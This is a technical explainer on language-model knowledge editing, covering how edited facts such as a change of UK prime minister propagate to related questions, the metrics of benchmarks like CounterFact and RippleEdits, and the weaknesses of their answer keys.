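# Testing whether an edited fact carries into related questions in a language model

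## What a model edit is and what it means for a fact to propagate

A large language model learns facts while being trained to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. Its weights (the numbers that determine its output) don't change after training, so those facts can become outdated. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining a large model for every such change is expensive. Model editing, or knowledge editing, is the attempt to make a trained model treat one new or altered fact as true without changing the rest of its behaviour.

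A new fact has propagated when an edit changes the model's answers to related questions in the right way. This is harder to achieve than getting the model to repeat the fact. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) pairs the sentence "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK" with two questions: in what year was the prime minister born, and to which party does the prime minister belong? The sentence answers neither, but a model that can use it should answer 1962 and the Labour Party, provided it learned those facts about Starmer in training.

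### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. Before the 2024 British election, one such triple was (United Kingdom, prime minister, Rishi Sunak). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, $o^*$, here Keir Starmer. To find out which object a model holds, an experimenter turns the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", and checks which continuation the model gives the highest probability.

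An edit can replace an object that the model already encodes for a fact, or add one that it lacks. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the first modification and the second injection. Changing a country's prime minister is a modification because the new name replaces the old one. Adding a sibling for the musician Prince is an injection because the siblings he already has remain. The same edit may be a modification in one model and an injection in another, depending on what each model already encodes.

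Whether an edit propagates also depends on the direction in which the fact is stated. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that their edits worked in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. By the same reasoning, an edit to the prompt "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" may not affect how the model completes "Keir Starmer holds the office of".

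The birth-year question chains two triples. The injected fact links the United Kingdom to Starmer, and (Keir Starmer, year of birth, 1962) links Starmer to the answer. This is a two-hop question, and Starmer, who is not named in it, is the bridge entity. Cohen and colleagues describe the pattern as a composition of relations. If $r$ links $s$ to $o^*$, and $r'$ links $o^*$ to $z^*$, then after the edit the compound relation $r \circ r'$ ("year of birth of the prime minister") should link $s$ to $z^*$. The edit supplies only the first hop and the model must already contain the second, so a wrong answer does not by itself prove that propagation failed.

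| Question | Right answer before the edit | Right answer after it | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer | Direct |
| In what year was the UK prime minister born? | 1980 | 1962 | Propagation |
| Which party does the UK prime minister belong to? | Conservative Party | Labour Party | Propagation |
| In what year was Keir Starmer born? | 1962 | 1962 | Specificity |
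| What is the capital of the UK? | London | London | Specificity |

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, use the same change of government to ask another propagation question: who is the prime minister's spouse? Cohen and colleagues define an edit's ripple effect as all the triples that a model must add, change or delete after the edit. The number of triples varies greatly. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France would change the Colosseum's country and the city's language, along with many other facts.

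### How researchers edit a model

The simplest way to edit a model is to keep training it. The experimenter trains the model on the new sentence, adjusting its weights in small steps along the gradient, the direction that makes the sentence more probable. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on a single example tends to overfit, so the model learns the example's exact wording, fails on rewordings, and may change its answers to unrelated questions.

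ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method by Meng, Bau and colleagues, changes one weight matrix in a middle layer. It treats the matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is computed from the subject's name, and ROME alters the matrix so that this key maps to a value that makes the model output the new object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers (six in the model GPT-J) and can insert thousands of facts at once.

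Mitchell and colleagues' MEND uses small additional networks to modify the gradient before it changes the weights. The experimenter first trains these networks on example edits, so that the edited model answers a paraphrase correctly and its output on a random unrelated input hardly changes. PropMEND keeps this design but trains the networks on propagation questions instead of paraphrases.

Placing the fact in the prompt does not change the model's weights. Cohen and colleagues do this by putting the words "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. The resulting score is the in-context baseline, which measures how well the model reasons with the fact when the prompt states it.

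Fine-tuning on synthetic documents uses far more training for each fact. A language model writes many texts that restate the fact or spell out its consequences, and the experimenter trains the target model on all of them. Liu and colleagues consider training on text that demonstrates propagation promising, but object that every new fact needs a large body of generated text.

### The early three-part test

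Early work checked whether an edited model gives the new object on the edit prompt, whether it also does so on a paraphrase, and whether unrelated facts stay unchanged. These checks, which Mitchell and colleagues call reliability, generality and locality, became standard through two datasets.

The older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions and answers about real facts. In the version that Meng, Bau and colleagues ran, each of 10,000 records holds a statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated statement. Write $P_G[x \mid p]$ for the probability that the edited model $G$ continues prompt $p$ with $x$, and $p(s_i, r_i)$ for the edit prompt of record $i$. Then

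$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\,o_i^* = \arg\max_x P_G[x \mid p(s_i, r_i)]\,\big]$$

$$\text{Paraphrase} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p \,\in\, \text{paraphrases}(s_i, r_i)}\big[\,o_i^* = \arg\max_x P_G[x \mid p]\,\big]$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\,u_i = \arg\max_x P_G[x \mid q_i]\,\big]$$

where each bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if not, and $q_i$ and $u_i$ are the unrelated prompt and its correct answer. (The appendix to the MEMIT paper writes the specificity formula with prompts about neighbouring subjects, although its main text describes a random unrelated fact.) Scoring goes token by token, a token being a word or piece of a word, so an answer with three of its four tokens right earns 0.75.

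The specificity score was nearly useless because it hardly changed after editing. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2%, and the seven editing methods that Meng, Bau and colleagues compared scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. They explain that the unrelated prompts come from a huge space of possible facts, whereas an edit does most of its damage to closely related subjects. The efficacy score was also flawed, because the unedited model could already answer some of the questions and scored 22.2%.

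CounterFact was their remedy. Its 21,919 records contain false facts to which the unedited model gives a low probability. One record turns the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker into a goaltender, and then checks other players, such as Clay Matthews Jr., who should still come out as linebackers. With $o^c$ for the original, correct object, the scores are

$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\,P_G[o_i^* \mid p(s_i, r_i)] > P_G[o_i^c \mid p(s_i, r_i)]\,\big]$$

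$$\text{PS} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p \,\in\, \text{paraphrases}}\big[\,P_G[o_i^* \mid p] > P_G[o_i^c \mid p]\,\big]$$

$$\text{NS} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p \,\in\, \text{neighbours}}\big[\,P_G[o_i^c \mid p] > P_G[o_i^* \mid p]\,\big]$$

for efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which stays low if any one of them is low. Two further measures look at freely generated text, one for repetitiveness and one for its similarity to reference texts that fit the new object.

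This does catch crude failures. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J reached 100% on efficacy but 10.3% on neighbourhood, so the new object had spread to almost nine in ten neighbouring prompts. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrase and 75.4% on neighbourhood, where the unedited model scored 78.1%.

These tests don't measure propagation, though. A model could answer "Keir Starmer" to every wording of the direct question, keep every unrelated fact, and get full marks, yet still give the prime minister's birth year as 1980. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested a set of counterfactual edits on Llama-2-7b-chat. ROME scored 98.6% on the edited fact and its paraphrases but 55.9% on what they call portability, which covers reasoning from the fact, its logical consequences and other names for the subject.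 The portability score somewhat overstates propagation, because a question that only swaps in another name for the subject still has the new object as its answer.

Comparing only two candidates can also mislead, because the new object can be more likely than the old one while a third continuation is more likely than both. Pohl and colleagues rescored CounterFact on GPT-J and found that MEMIT ranked first of four editors when they compared the likelihoods of the two objects (0.866), but last when they checked, token by token, whether the model would produce the new object (0.312).

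### Two meanings of "efficacy"

In the formulas above, efficacy means only direct recall. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses the term this way, defining the efficacy score as the share of cases in which the new object is more probable than the original one on the edit prompt.

Other recent work uses "efficacy" more broadly. Liu and colleagues describe it as the model's ability to use the fact in various contexts. They sort the six question types of RippleEdits, the benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, into four that measure efficacy and two that measure specificity. In this sense, an efficacy question is any direct or propagation question whose answer should reflect the edit. The broader meaning is sensible, because a user who updates the prime minister presumably wants the party updated too, but it makes efficacy scores hard to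 compare across papers. MEMIT's own paper reports an efficacy of 98.9% after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. Liu and colleagues report 16.0% for MEMIT on a test in which every efficacy question requires a second fact. They used a different model (Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which scored 8.0% unedited), so this is not a controlled comparison, but the two figures clearly measure different abilities.

A specificity question, by contrast, is one whose answer should be the same before and after the edit. Many authors use the term "locality" instead of "specificity". Some score it by whether the edited model gives the correct answer, others by whether it gives the same answer as before, right or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues compare the whole output distributions of the original and edited models using the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x))$, which is zero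 when the two are identical.

### Propagation and surface effects

An edited model can fail the birth-year question in two ways. It may answer 1980, as it would have before the edit, or it may answer "Keir Starmer", which isn't a year. In the second case, the edit has changed the output, but only by associating the new object with words in the prompt.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call this second failure editing overfit. Their example is an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, after which the model answers "Steve Jobs" when someone asks which college the founder of Microsoft attended. They measured how often this happens by recording the probabilities of the new object and of the correct answer, before and after ROME edited GPT-J:

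| Type of question (example) | Probability of the new object | Probability of the correct answer | Cases where the correct answer is more probable than the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop (which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?) | 0.27% → 41.03% | 5.20% → 17.96% | 94.16% → 34.91% |
| Same subject, other relation (when was Microsoft founded?) | 0.63% → 54.15% | 6.95% → 1.80% | 80.35% → 6.77% |
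| Other subject, same relation (who is the founder of Amazon?) | 0.31% → 2.51% | 9.43% → 8.41% | 84.28% → 79.64% |

In the two-hop row, the correct answer became more than three times as probable, so the edit partly propagated, but the new object's probability rose far more. A test that compared only the old answer with the correct new one would not have shown this. The edit would have looked successful, because the correct answer was more probable than the old one in 80.92% of cases, up from 30.66%.

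The other two rows show why ROME scored so well on the early tests. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and vary the subject, and ROME does little harm on these. The damage appears on prompts about the same subject with a different relation, which the three scores don't measure. GPT-J dates from 2021, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to newer models.

A likely cause is the training target. These methods raise the probability of the new object on the edit prompt, often by a large amount. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports average probabilities of 98–99% for facts inserted with two later methods, AlphaEdit and EMMET. These are much higher than the probabilities an unedited model gives to ordinary facts, and the paper treats this as a clear sign of overfitting.

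Rarely repeating the new object doesn't prove that an edit has propagated either. In the same experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models edited with MEND or a constrained form of fine-tuning repeated the new object much less often on two-hop questions, but they also did poorly on paraphrases, which suggests that the edits had barely worked. For some propagation questions, the new object is also the right answer, so a model that merely repeats it scores the same as one that worked the answer out.

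## Deciding which other answers should change

To score a propagation question, a researcher needs to know the right answer. If the edit reflects a real change, such as a new prime minister, the researcher can look the answer up. But many test edits are invented, and no reference work records what else would be true if they were real. For example, one CounterFact edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. This could mean that the museum is now in Italy or that Rome is now in France, and a question about the museum's country has no right answer until the researcher chooses between them.

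Some consequences of an edit are strict, meaning they hold in every situation where the edit is true. If Nicholas Carminowe is a sibling of Prince, then Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe. Others are only probable, such as a woman's husband sharing her citizenship. In other cases, the edit leaves the answer undetermined because several situations fit it equally well.

### Strict rules

Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for each relation in RippleEdits. For example, one rule is that being a sibling is symmetric, and another is that location is transitive (if a museum is in a city and the city is in a country, the museum is in that country).

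*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether an edit carries into statements that the edited fact entails. The researchers took true statements that a model of about 100 million parameters had labelled false, such as "A viper is a vertebrate", and edited the model to label them true. They then checked entailed statements such as "A viper has a brain". The model labelled 58.3% of the entailed statements correctly before the edit and 72–76% after it, depending on the editing method. After ten edits in a row, the figure was 61% with ordinary gradient descent and 49–50% with trained editors, which is about what guessing gives on true-or-false questions. Some of these failures probably have little to do with editing, because a model that doesn't apply a rule before an edit is unlikely to apply it afterwards. For example, if a viper has no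 brain, it can't be a vertebrate, but the unedited models followed this kind of reverse inference only 16.5% of the time.

Even a rule without exceptions may not settle which answer should change. It excludes a combination of facts, but any of those facts could be the one to give way. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, discuss the rule that a person's father is also the father of that person's sibling. Suppose an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings when they have different fathers. Either Alice now has Carol's father or Carol has Alice's, and the rule is satisfied both ways. ChainEdit, which uses rules to generate additional edits, records both options and leaves the choice to the user. (The rule isn't really strict either, since half-siblings can have different fathers. Nor is another of its rules, that a person's mother is the father's spouse.)

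### What a bare counterfactual leaves open

Location rules run into the same problem, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, show with an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be everything a model holds true before the edit, $\mathcal{E}$ the edit, and $\mathcal{B}(X)$ everything that follows logically from $X$. To derive any consequences, the editor must choose some old facts to hold fixed, $\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}} \subseteq \mathcal{K}$, which the paper calls the deduction anchor. The old facts that have to go are then

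$$\mathcal{K}^{D} = \{\,p \in \mathcal{K} \mid \neg p \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}} \cup \mathcal{E})\,\}.$$

Suppose the edit is "the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo". If the anchor, the set of old facts kept alongside the edit, is empty, almost nothing follows from the edit except rewordings of it. If the anchor contains every old fact that the edit doesn't contradict by itself, it contains both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France". Combined with the edit, the first implies that the tower is in Japan, and the second implies that Tokyo is in France. These facts contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

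In practice the problem is smaller than the proof suggests, because nearly everyone would keep Tokyo in Japan. Keeping it there is still a choice about the anchor, which most benchmarks leave unstated. The choice is harder for questions further from the edit, such as whether Gustave Eiffel's company worked in Japan.

*EVEDIT* addresses this problem by replacing the bare fact with a description of an event that would bring it about. GPT-3.5 wrote these descriptions for CounterFact edits, along with five questions for each. At least one question had to be impossible to answer from the description, so that "I don't know" was the correct answer. Models do poorly at identifying these questions; the paper's own editing method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.31.

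An event description also shows whether the world has changed or the old record was wrong, which a triple such as (Louvre, city, Rome) doesn't show. Logicians call the first case belief update and the second belief revision, a distinction that *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) sets out. If the Louvre moved to Rome last year, it was still in Paris in 1990, but if it was always in Rome, the answer about 1990 changes too.

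There is some evidence that models also handle an edit better when they are told its cause. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forced unedited models to begin an answer with a false fact, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and let them continue. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct then contradicted the statement in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt explained how the change happened (the tower was dismantled and moved under a diplomatic agreement), the figure fell to 6.6%. Li and colleagues take the 95.6% as proof that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed. That seems too strong, since an unedited model that corrects a falsehood it was made to write is doing what its developers want. The explanation also stated the new fact a second time. Still, the experiment supports stating the cause of a counterfactual edit, both for the model and for whoever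 writes the answers.

### Editing as belief revision

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that these difficulties are old. Researchers want an edited model to take in a new fact and stay consistent, which is also the aim of belief revision in philosophy. They use "belief revision" broadly, for any rational response to new information. Under the classical theory, an agent faced with a contradiction should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. Philosophers have proposed many standards for identifying those beliefs but have not agreed on one.

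The paper lists twelve open problems, several of which concern the answer key directly:

- **Many possible worlds.** If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turn out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Even "the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street" leaves the new address open.
- **Background beliefs.** Two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different beliefs. The right answer for an edited model therefore depends on what else that model believes, which may differ from what the test's author believes.
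- **Unknown consequences.** Nobody can say what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese, yet extreme edits like this would be the hardest test of an editing method.
- **Uncertain links between facts.** Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

The last example shows that the labels are unsettled. In the 2021 paper, which has the same first author, "A viper is venomous" is an example of a statement that should not change when the model learns that a viper is a vertebrate. Under the 2024 view, a similar question would be a propagation question.

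### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world to get exact answers for probable consequences. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Five pairs of relations depended on each other, so that where someone studied, for instance, influenced that person's occupation. They trained a model of 83 million parameters on these sentences until it had memorised over 90% of 100,000 true facts.

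A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences supplied the right answers. For a subject $s$, it computes the probability of a downstream object $o_d$ (an occupation) by averaging over the possible upstream objects $o_u$ (universities):

$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Both terms on the right come from counting sentences. An edit adds 1,000 new observations to the count, or the smallest number that raises the new fact's probability to 0.95. In one test, editing Grace Stone Coates's university changed her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

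The edits did not carry into the language model's downstream answers. The researchers edited the model with a light form of fine-tuning, then looked at the edits that should have changed the downstream answer. On these, accuracy on the edited fact rose from 0.90 to 1.00, while accuracy on the downstream fact fell from 0.97 to 0.01. The average gap between the model's downstream probabilities and the Bayesian ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59. Over all edits, downstream accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.76, because most edits did not change the correct downstream answer. A model that kept its old answers would also score close to zero on the selected cases, so the 0.01 suggests that the edits failed to propagate rather than that they damaged the model.

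It is unclear how far this carries over to larger models. The model was tiny, it had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and the paper tried only one editing method. The answer key also relies on the fact that occupation in the artificial world depends on the university alone, so its formula has no term for sentences about Coates's own occupation. In real life, someone who had read many times that Coates was a producer would hardly change their mind on learning that she went to a different university.

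### Rules mined from a knowledge graph

Writing rules by hand is slow, so some researchers extract them automatically. A rule miner such as AMIE3 searches a knowledge graph (a large collection of triples) for patterns that recur often, even if they have exceptions. In *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024) used AMIE3 to work out which further facts an edit should change. They acknowledge that the mined rules don't always hold, and weight each by a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true.

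In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to build a test. They took questions from two existing editing datasets, MLaKE and MQuAKE, collected triples about the entities in them from the knowledge graph DBpedia, and ran AMIE3 on those triples. A language model then wrote questions and answers from the rules and triples. In their leading example, they change the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from British to Australian, and her husband's nationality is supposed to change with it. This is a probable consequence at best, and it has the same weakness as the Coates case, since a model may have good independent evidence about the husband.

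For an edit from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ with $k$ relevant rules, they define logical consistency as

$$\text{Consistency}(a_i, a_i') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}\Big[P_{L^*}\big(\hat{o}_c^{(j)} \mid q_c^{(j)}\big) > P_{L}\big(o_c^{(j)} \mid q_c^{(j)}\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the original model, $L^*$ the edited one, $q_c^{(j)}$ the question from rule $j$, $o_c^{(j)}$ its old answer and $\hat{o}_c^{(j)}$ its new one. The comparison runs across two models, which gives odd results. If the original model gave the old answer a probability of 2%, the edited model passes by giving the new answer only 3%. If the old answer had 90% and the new one gets 80%, the edit fails.

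The published results use other measures: exact match, and an F1 score for the words that the model's answer shares with the expected one. The models are three sizes of GPT-2, a family from 2019. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Editing method and model | MLaKE, direct | MLaKE, rule-based | MQuAKE, direct | MQuAKE, rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.36 | 8.67 | 4.21 | 1.91 |
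| ROME, GPT-2 large | 10.23 | 6.08 | 2.13 | 2.42 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.58 | 0.45 | 9.10 | 0.28 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL | 17.15 | 0.63 | 4.25 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 | 4.67 | 18.53 |

The paper's headline figure, a gap of up to 24% between direct and entailed knowledge, comes from constrained fine-tuning of GPT-2 large on MLaKE (24.58 against 0.45). The MQuAKE scores can't show whether edits propagate. With ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, exact match on the direct questions was 0.0 at every model size, so by that measure the edits themselves failed.

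The last row is stranger because Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes individual neurons linked to a fact, did far better on the rule-based questions than on the direct ones. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues credit the method with good generalisation. A simpler explanation is that the model could already answer many of the rule-based questions before the edit. Scores for the unedited model would show whether it could, but the results don't include them.

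The sample questions in the paper support the same conclusion. All three derive from a question about where the astronomer Carl Sagan worked, so an edit would change his workplace. One rule states that if two things share a thumbnail image, one is the "primary topic" of the other. The other two rules infer "primary topic" from who influenced whom. The generated questions ask for Sagan's occupation (twice) and his college. None of the rules leads to a conclusion about occupations or colleges, and Sagan would still be an author if he changed employers. The expected answer for his college is Cornell University, where he taught, but he studied at the University of Chicago. Three samples are too few to judge the whole dataset, but a correct edit would not change the right answer to any of these questions, so they are closer to specificity questions.

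### Which answers can be defended

An answer that strictly follows from the edit is defensible if the test also specifies which old facts stay true. Basing the edit on a real or described event does this, and a closed logic puzzle does it completely. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changes one premise in such a puzzle, so the correct conclusion is known exactly, but the test is less realistic. The expected answer must also agree with the model's other knowledge. Dong and colleagues point out that a model can reason correctly from an edit and still be marked wrong because it places a university in a different city than the knowledge graph does.

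Testing only strict consequences would miss much of what makes new information useful. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lionel Messi moving to Inter Milan. A well-informed person would expect the club's ticket revenue to rise, although nothing guarantees it. The paper's benchmark has 10,150 questions about such tendencies, written by GPT-3.5. Two rounds of human annotation of the test questions agreed 95.6% of the time, which is good evidence that people share these expectations, but not that the expectations are accurate. Agreement was probably so high because the questions ask only for a broad trend, and it would be much harder to agree on an exact probability.

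Probable consequences are therefore worth testing, but they should be scored separately and with a suitable measure. For the Hobson edit, a fair test would check whether the model now considers it more likely that the husband is Australian, not whether it now answers "Australian". Some open-ended tests of implanted facts go further and have the model give causal implications and rough numerical estimates.

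If the edit doesn't determine the answer to a question, the test should either drop the question or accept "unknown". Peng and colleagues accept "unknown" when they ask who captains Inter Miami after an edit in which Messi leaves the club.

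## The RippleEdits benchmark and its six kinds of question

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata facts, with each edit changing a fact's object or adding a new one. Working out the right answers separately for each edit is slow, so they wrote rules by hand for each relation. These rules generate about two dozen questions per edit. The questions stay within two hops of the edit's subject or object, so they don't test more distant consequences.

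### The six types

The running example gives the musician Prince a new sibling by injecting the fact (Prince, sibling, Nicholas Carminowe). Before the edit, Prince has a sister, the singer Tyka Nelson. His mother is Mattie Shaw, and he founded the label Paisley Park Records. Nicholas Carminowe is a member of parliament and has a sibling, John Carminowe. In the definitions below, $s$ is the subject of the edit, $r$ its relation, $o$ the old object and $o^*$ the new one.

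*Logical generalization* covers facts that follow from the edit by a rule about its relation. If the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, then Prince must also be a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe, because being a sibling is symmetric. For each relation $r$, Cohen and colleagues listed a set $D_r$ of relations that depend on it, and for each $r' \in D_r$ wrote a rule that gives the new object $z'$. The questions test the facts $(x, r', z')$, where $x$ can be $s$, $o$ or $o^*$.

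*Compositionality I* uses the same two-hop pattern as the question about the prime minister's birth year. It combines the edit with a further fact about the new object, $(o^*, r', z^*)$, and tests the resulting fact, $(s, r \circ r', z^*)$. For example, if the edit makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince, and Carminowe is a member of parliament, then the professions of Prince's siblings now include member of parliament.

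*Compositionality II* questions start from another subject that is linked to the edited one. If $(s', r', s)$ is true, then $(s', r' \circ r, o^*)$ should be true after the edit. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of the label's founder now include Carminowe. Prince is the bridge entity and the new object is the answer, so a model can answer correctly by repeating the injected fact.

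*Subject aliasing* asks the direct question under another name for the subject. The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson should include Carminowe too.

*Preservation* applies to relations that can have several objects. If $(s, r, o')$ was true for another object $o'$ before the edit, it should stay true afterwards, so Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister. Dong and colleagues note that this type is labelled "forgetfulness" in the released data, and later papers use either name.

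*Relation specificity* questions cover other facts about the subject, $(s, r', z)$, where $r'$ is not in $D_r$. In the example, Prince's mother should still be Mattie Shaw.

That last example conflicts with the rule for sibling edits that Cohen and colleagues use to illustrate logical generalization: if $s$ has a sibling $s'$, and $z'$ is the mother of $s'$, then $z'$ is also the mother of $s$. This rule puts "mother" in $D_{\text{sibling}}$, so Prince's mother should become Carminowe's mother. The rule has the same ambiguity as the one about siblings sharing a father, since either person's mother could be the one to change. The generator probably never asks this question after a sibling edit, because it draws specificity questions only from relations outside $D_r$.

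Liu and colleagues word the questions and list the accepted answers as follows:

| Type | Question | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The siblings of Nicholas Carminowe are | Prince; John Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of the siblings of Prince are | Member of parliament; singer |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are | Nicholas Carminowe; Tyka Nelson |
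| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson are | Nicholas Carminowe; Tyka Nelson |
| Preservation | The siblings of Prince are | Nicholas Carminowe; Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | The mother of Prince is | Mattie Shaw |

The first four rows should test whether the edit propagated, but each has an accepted answer that was already true before the edit. RippleEdits counts a response as correct if it matches any one accepted answer, so a model that ignored the edit could say "singer" or "Tyka Nelson" and pass. Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter construction for compositionality I, which takes the answer only from facts about the new object. Their wording for preservation is also stricter because it requires an object "which is not" the new one, so repeating "Nicholas Carminowe" would fail. The problem affects only relations with several objects, such as siblings or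 awards. A country has one capital, so if an edit changes the capital, the old answer is wrong.

Later papers often use only part of the scheme. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reports subject aliasing, relation specificity and both kinds of compositionality, but leaves out logical generalization and preservation. Dong and colleagues merge the two kinds of compositionality into one "reasoning" score. An average score on RippleEdits can therefore cover quite different questions in different papers.

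### Where the edits and questions come from

The edits come in three subsets. For the *recent* subset, Cohen and colleagues sampled facts modified in Wikidata within 250 days after July 2022 and injected them unchanged. This simulates updating an out-of-date model. The simulation worked for the models of the time, but a model trained after early 2023 may well have seen these facts already.

The *random* and *popular* subsets contain false facts. For the random subset, the researchers sorted Wikidata's entities into ten groups by the number of triples about them and drew 200 facts from each group. That makes 2,000 facts, twice the size of the finished subset, so half must have been dropped later. Most entities in Wikidata are obscure, and editing can't revise a fact the model never learned. The popular subset therefore includes only subjects whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed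 in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

The researchers made a fact false by replacing its object with one picked at random from up to 100,000 other triples with the same relation. One edit makes London the capital of France, and another makes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina the wife of Bill Gates. The new object is the right type of thing, a city for a capital or a person for a spouse. It need not be plausible in any other way, and it comes with no description of how the change came about, so these edits leave many questions open, as bare counterfactuals always do.

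The generator builds the questions from the definitions. For compositionality I, it goes through every triple whose subject is the new object, and for compositionality II, every triple whose object is the edited subject. Aliases come from Wikidata. A template such as "The date of birth of … is" turns each triple into a prompt for the model to complete. Cohen and colleagues wrote the rules and templates by hand, so they limited the benchmark to 54 relations.

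They then checked 200 random questions. All 200 were "sound" and 98.5% were grammatical, the exceptions being questions with names in other languages. A question was sound if its relation fit its subject, so "The capital of Hillary Clinton is" would have failed. The check did not cover the harder requirement that the expected answer follow from the edit, so the question about Prince's mother would pass with either answer.

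By design, RippleEdits doesn't include paraphrases of the edit, edits made in batches, or questions about distant facts. For example, an edit to the capital of France shouldn't change the model's answer about the population of Poland, but the benchmark has no questions to test this.

### How many edits there are

The paper's abstract gives the size as "5K" edits, but its table of statistics lists 2,000 recent, 1,000 random and 1,000 popular edits, for a total of 4,000. Liu and colleagues combined the three subsets and split them into 3,686 edits for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, or 4,686 in all. Most likely, the released files hold more edits than the table lists, and "5K" is that larger number rounded up.

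The number of questions differs much more. Multiplying the averages in the original table by the number of edits gives about 98,000 questions, while the splits that Liu and colleagues used contain 44,602:

| Type | Original table (calculated) | Later splits |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 11,200 | 2,729 |
| Compositionality I | 34,200 | 14,486 |
| Compositionality II | 19,200 | 2,316 |
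| Subject aliasing | 9,600 | 6,390 |
| Preservation | 2,100 | 2,467 |
| Relation specificity | 21,700 | 16,214 |

Neither paper explains the difference. The later figures may count a question with several right answers once, where the earlier ones count it several times. That would not explain the fall in compositionality II, where the generator makes a separate question for each new starting point. It is therefore safer to count the questions in the files being run. Compositionality I and relation specificity make up 57% of the questions in the original table and 69% in the later splits, so an average over all questions mostly reflects those two types.

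### The 2023 results

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though not every method on every model. They also ran the in-context baseline, including on GPT-3. The model generated up to 20 tokens, and an answer was right if any alias of an accepted object appeared in them. These are some of the scores on the popular subset, in per cent:

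| Model and method | Logical gen. | Comp. I | Comp. II | Relation spec. | Aliasing | Preservation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 25.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 21.2 | 100 | 100 | 43.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 5.5 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 36.4 | 29.4 | 41.6 | 50.8 | 100 | 100 | 59.7 |
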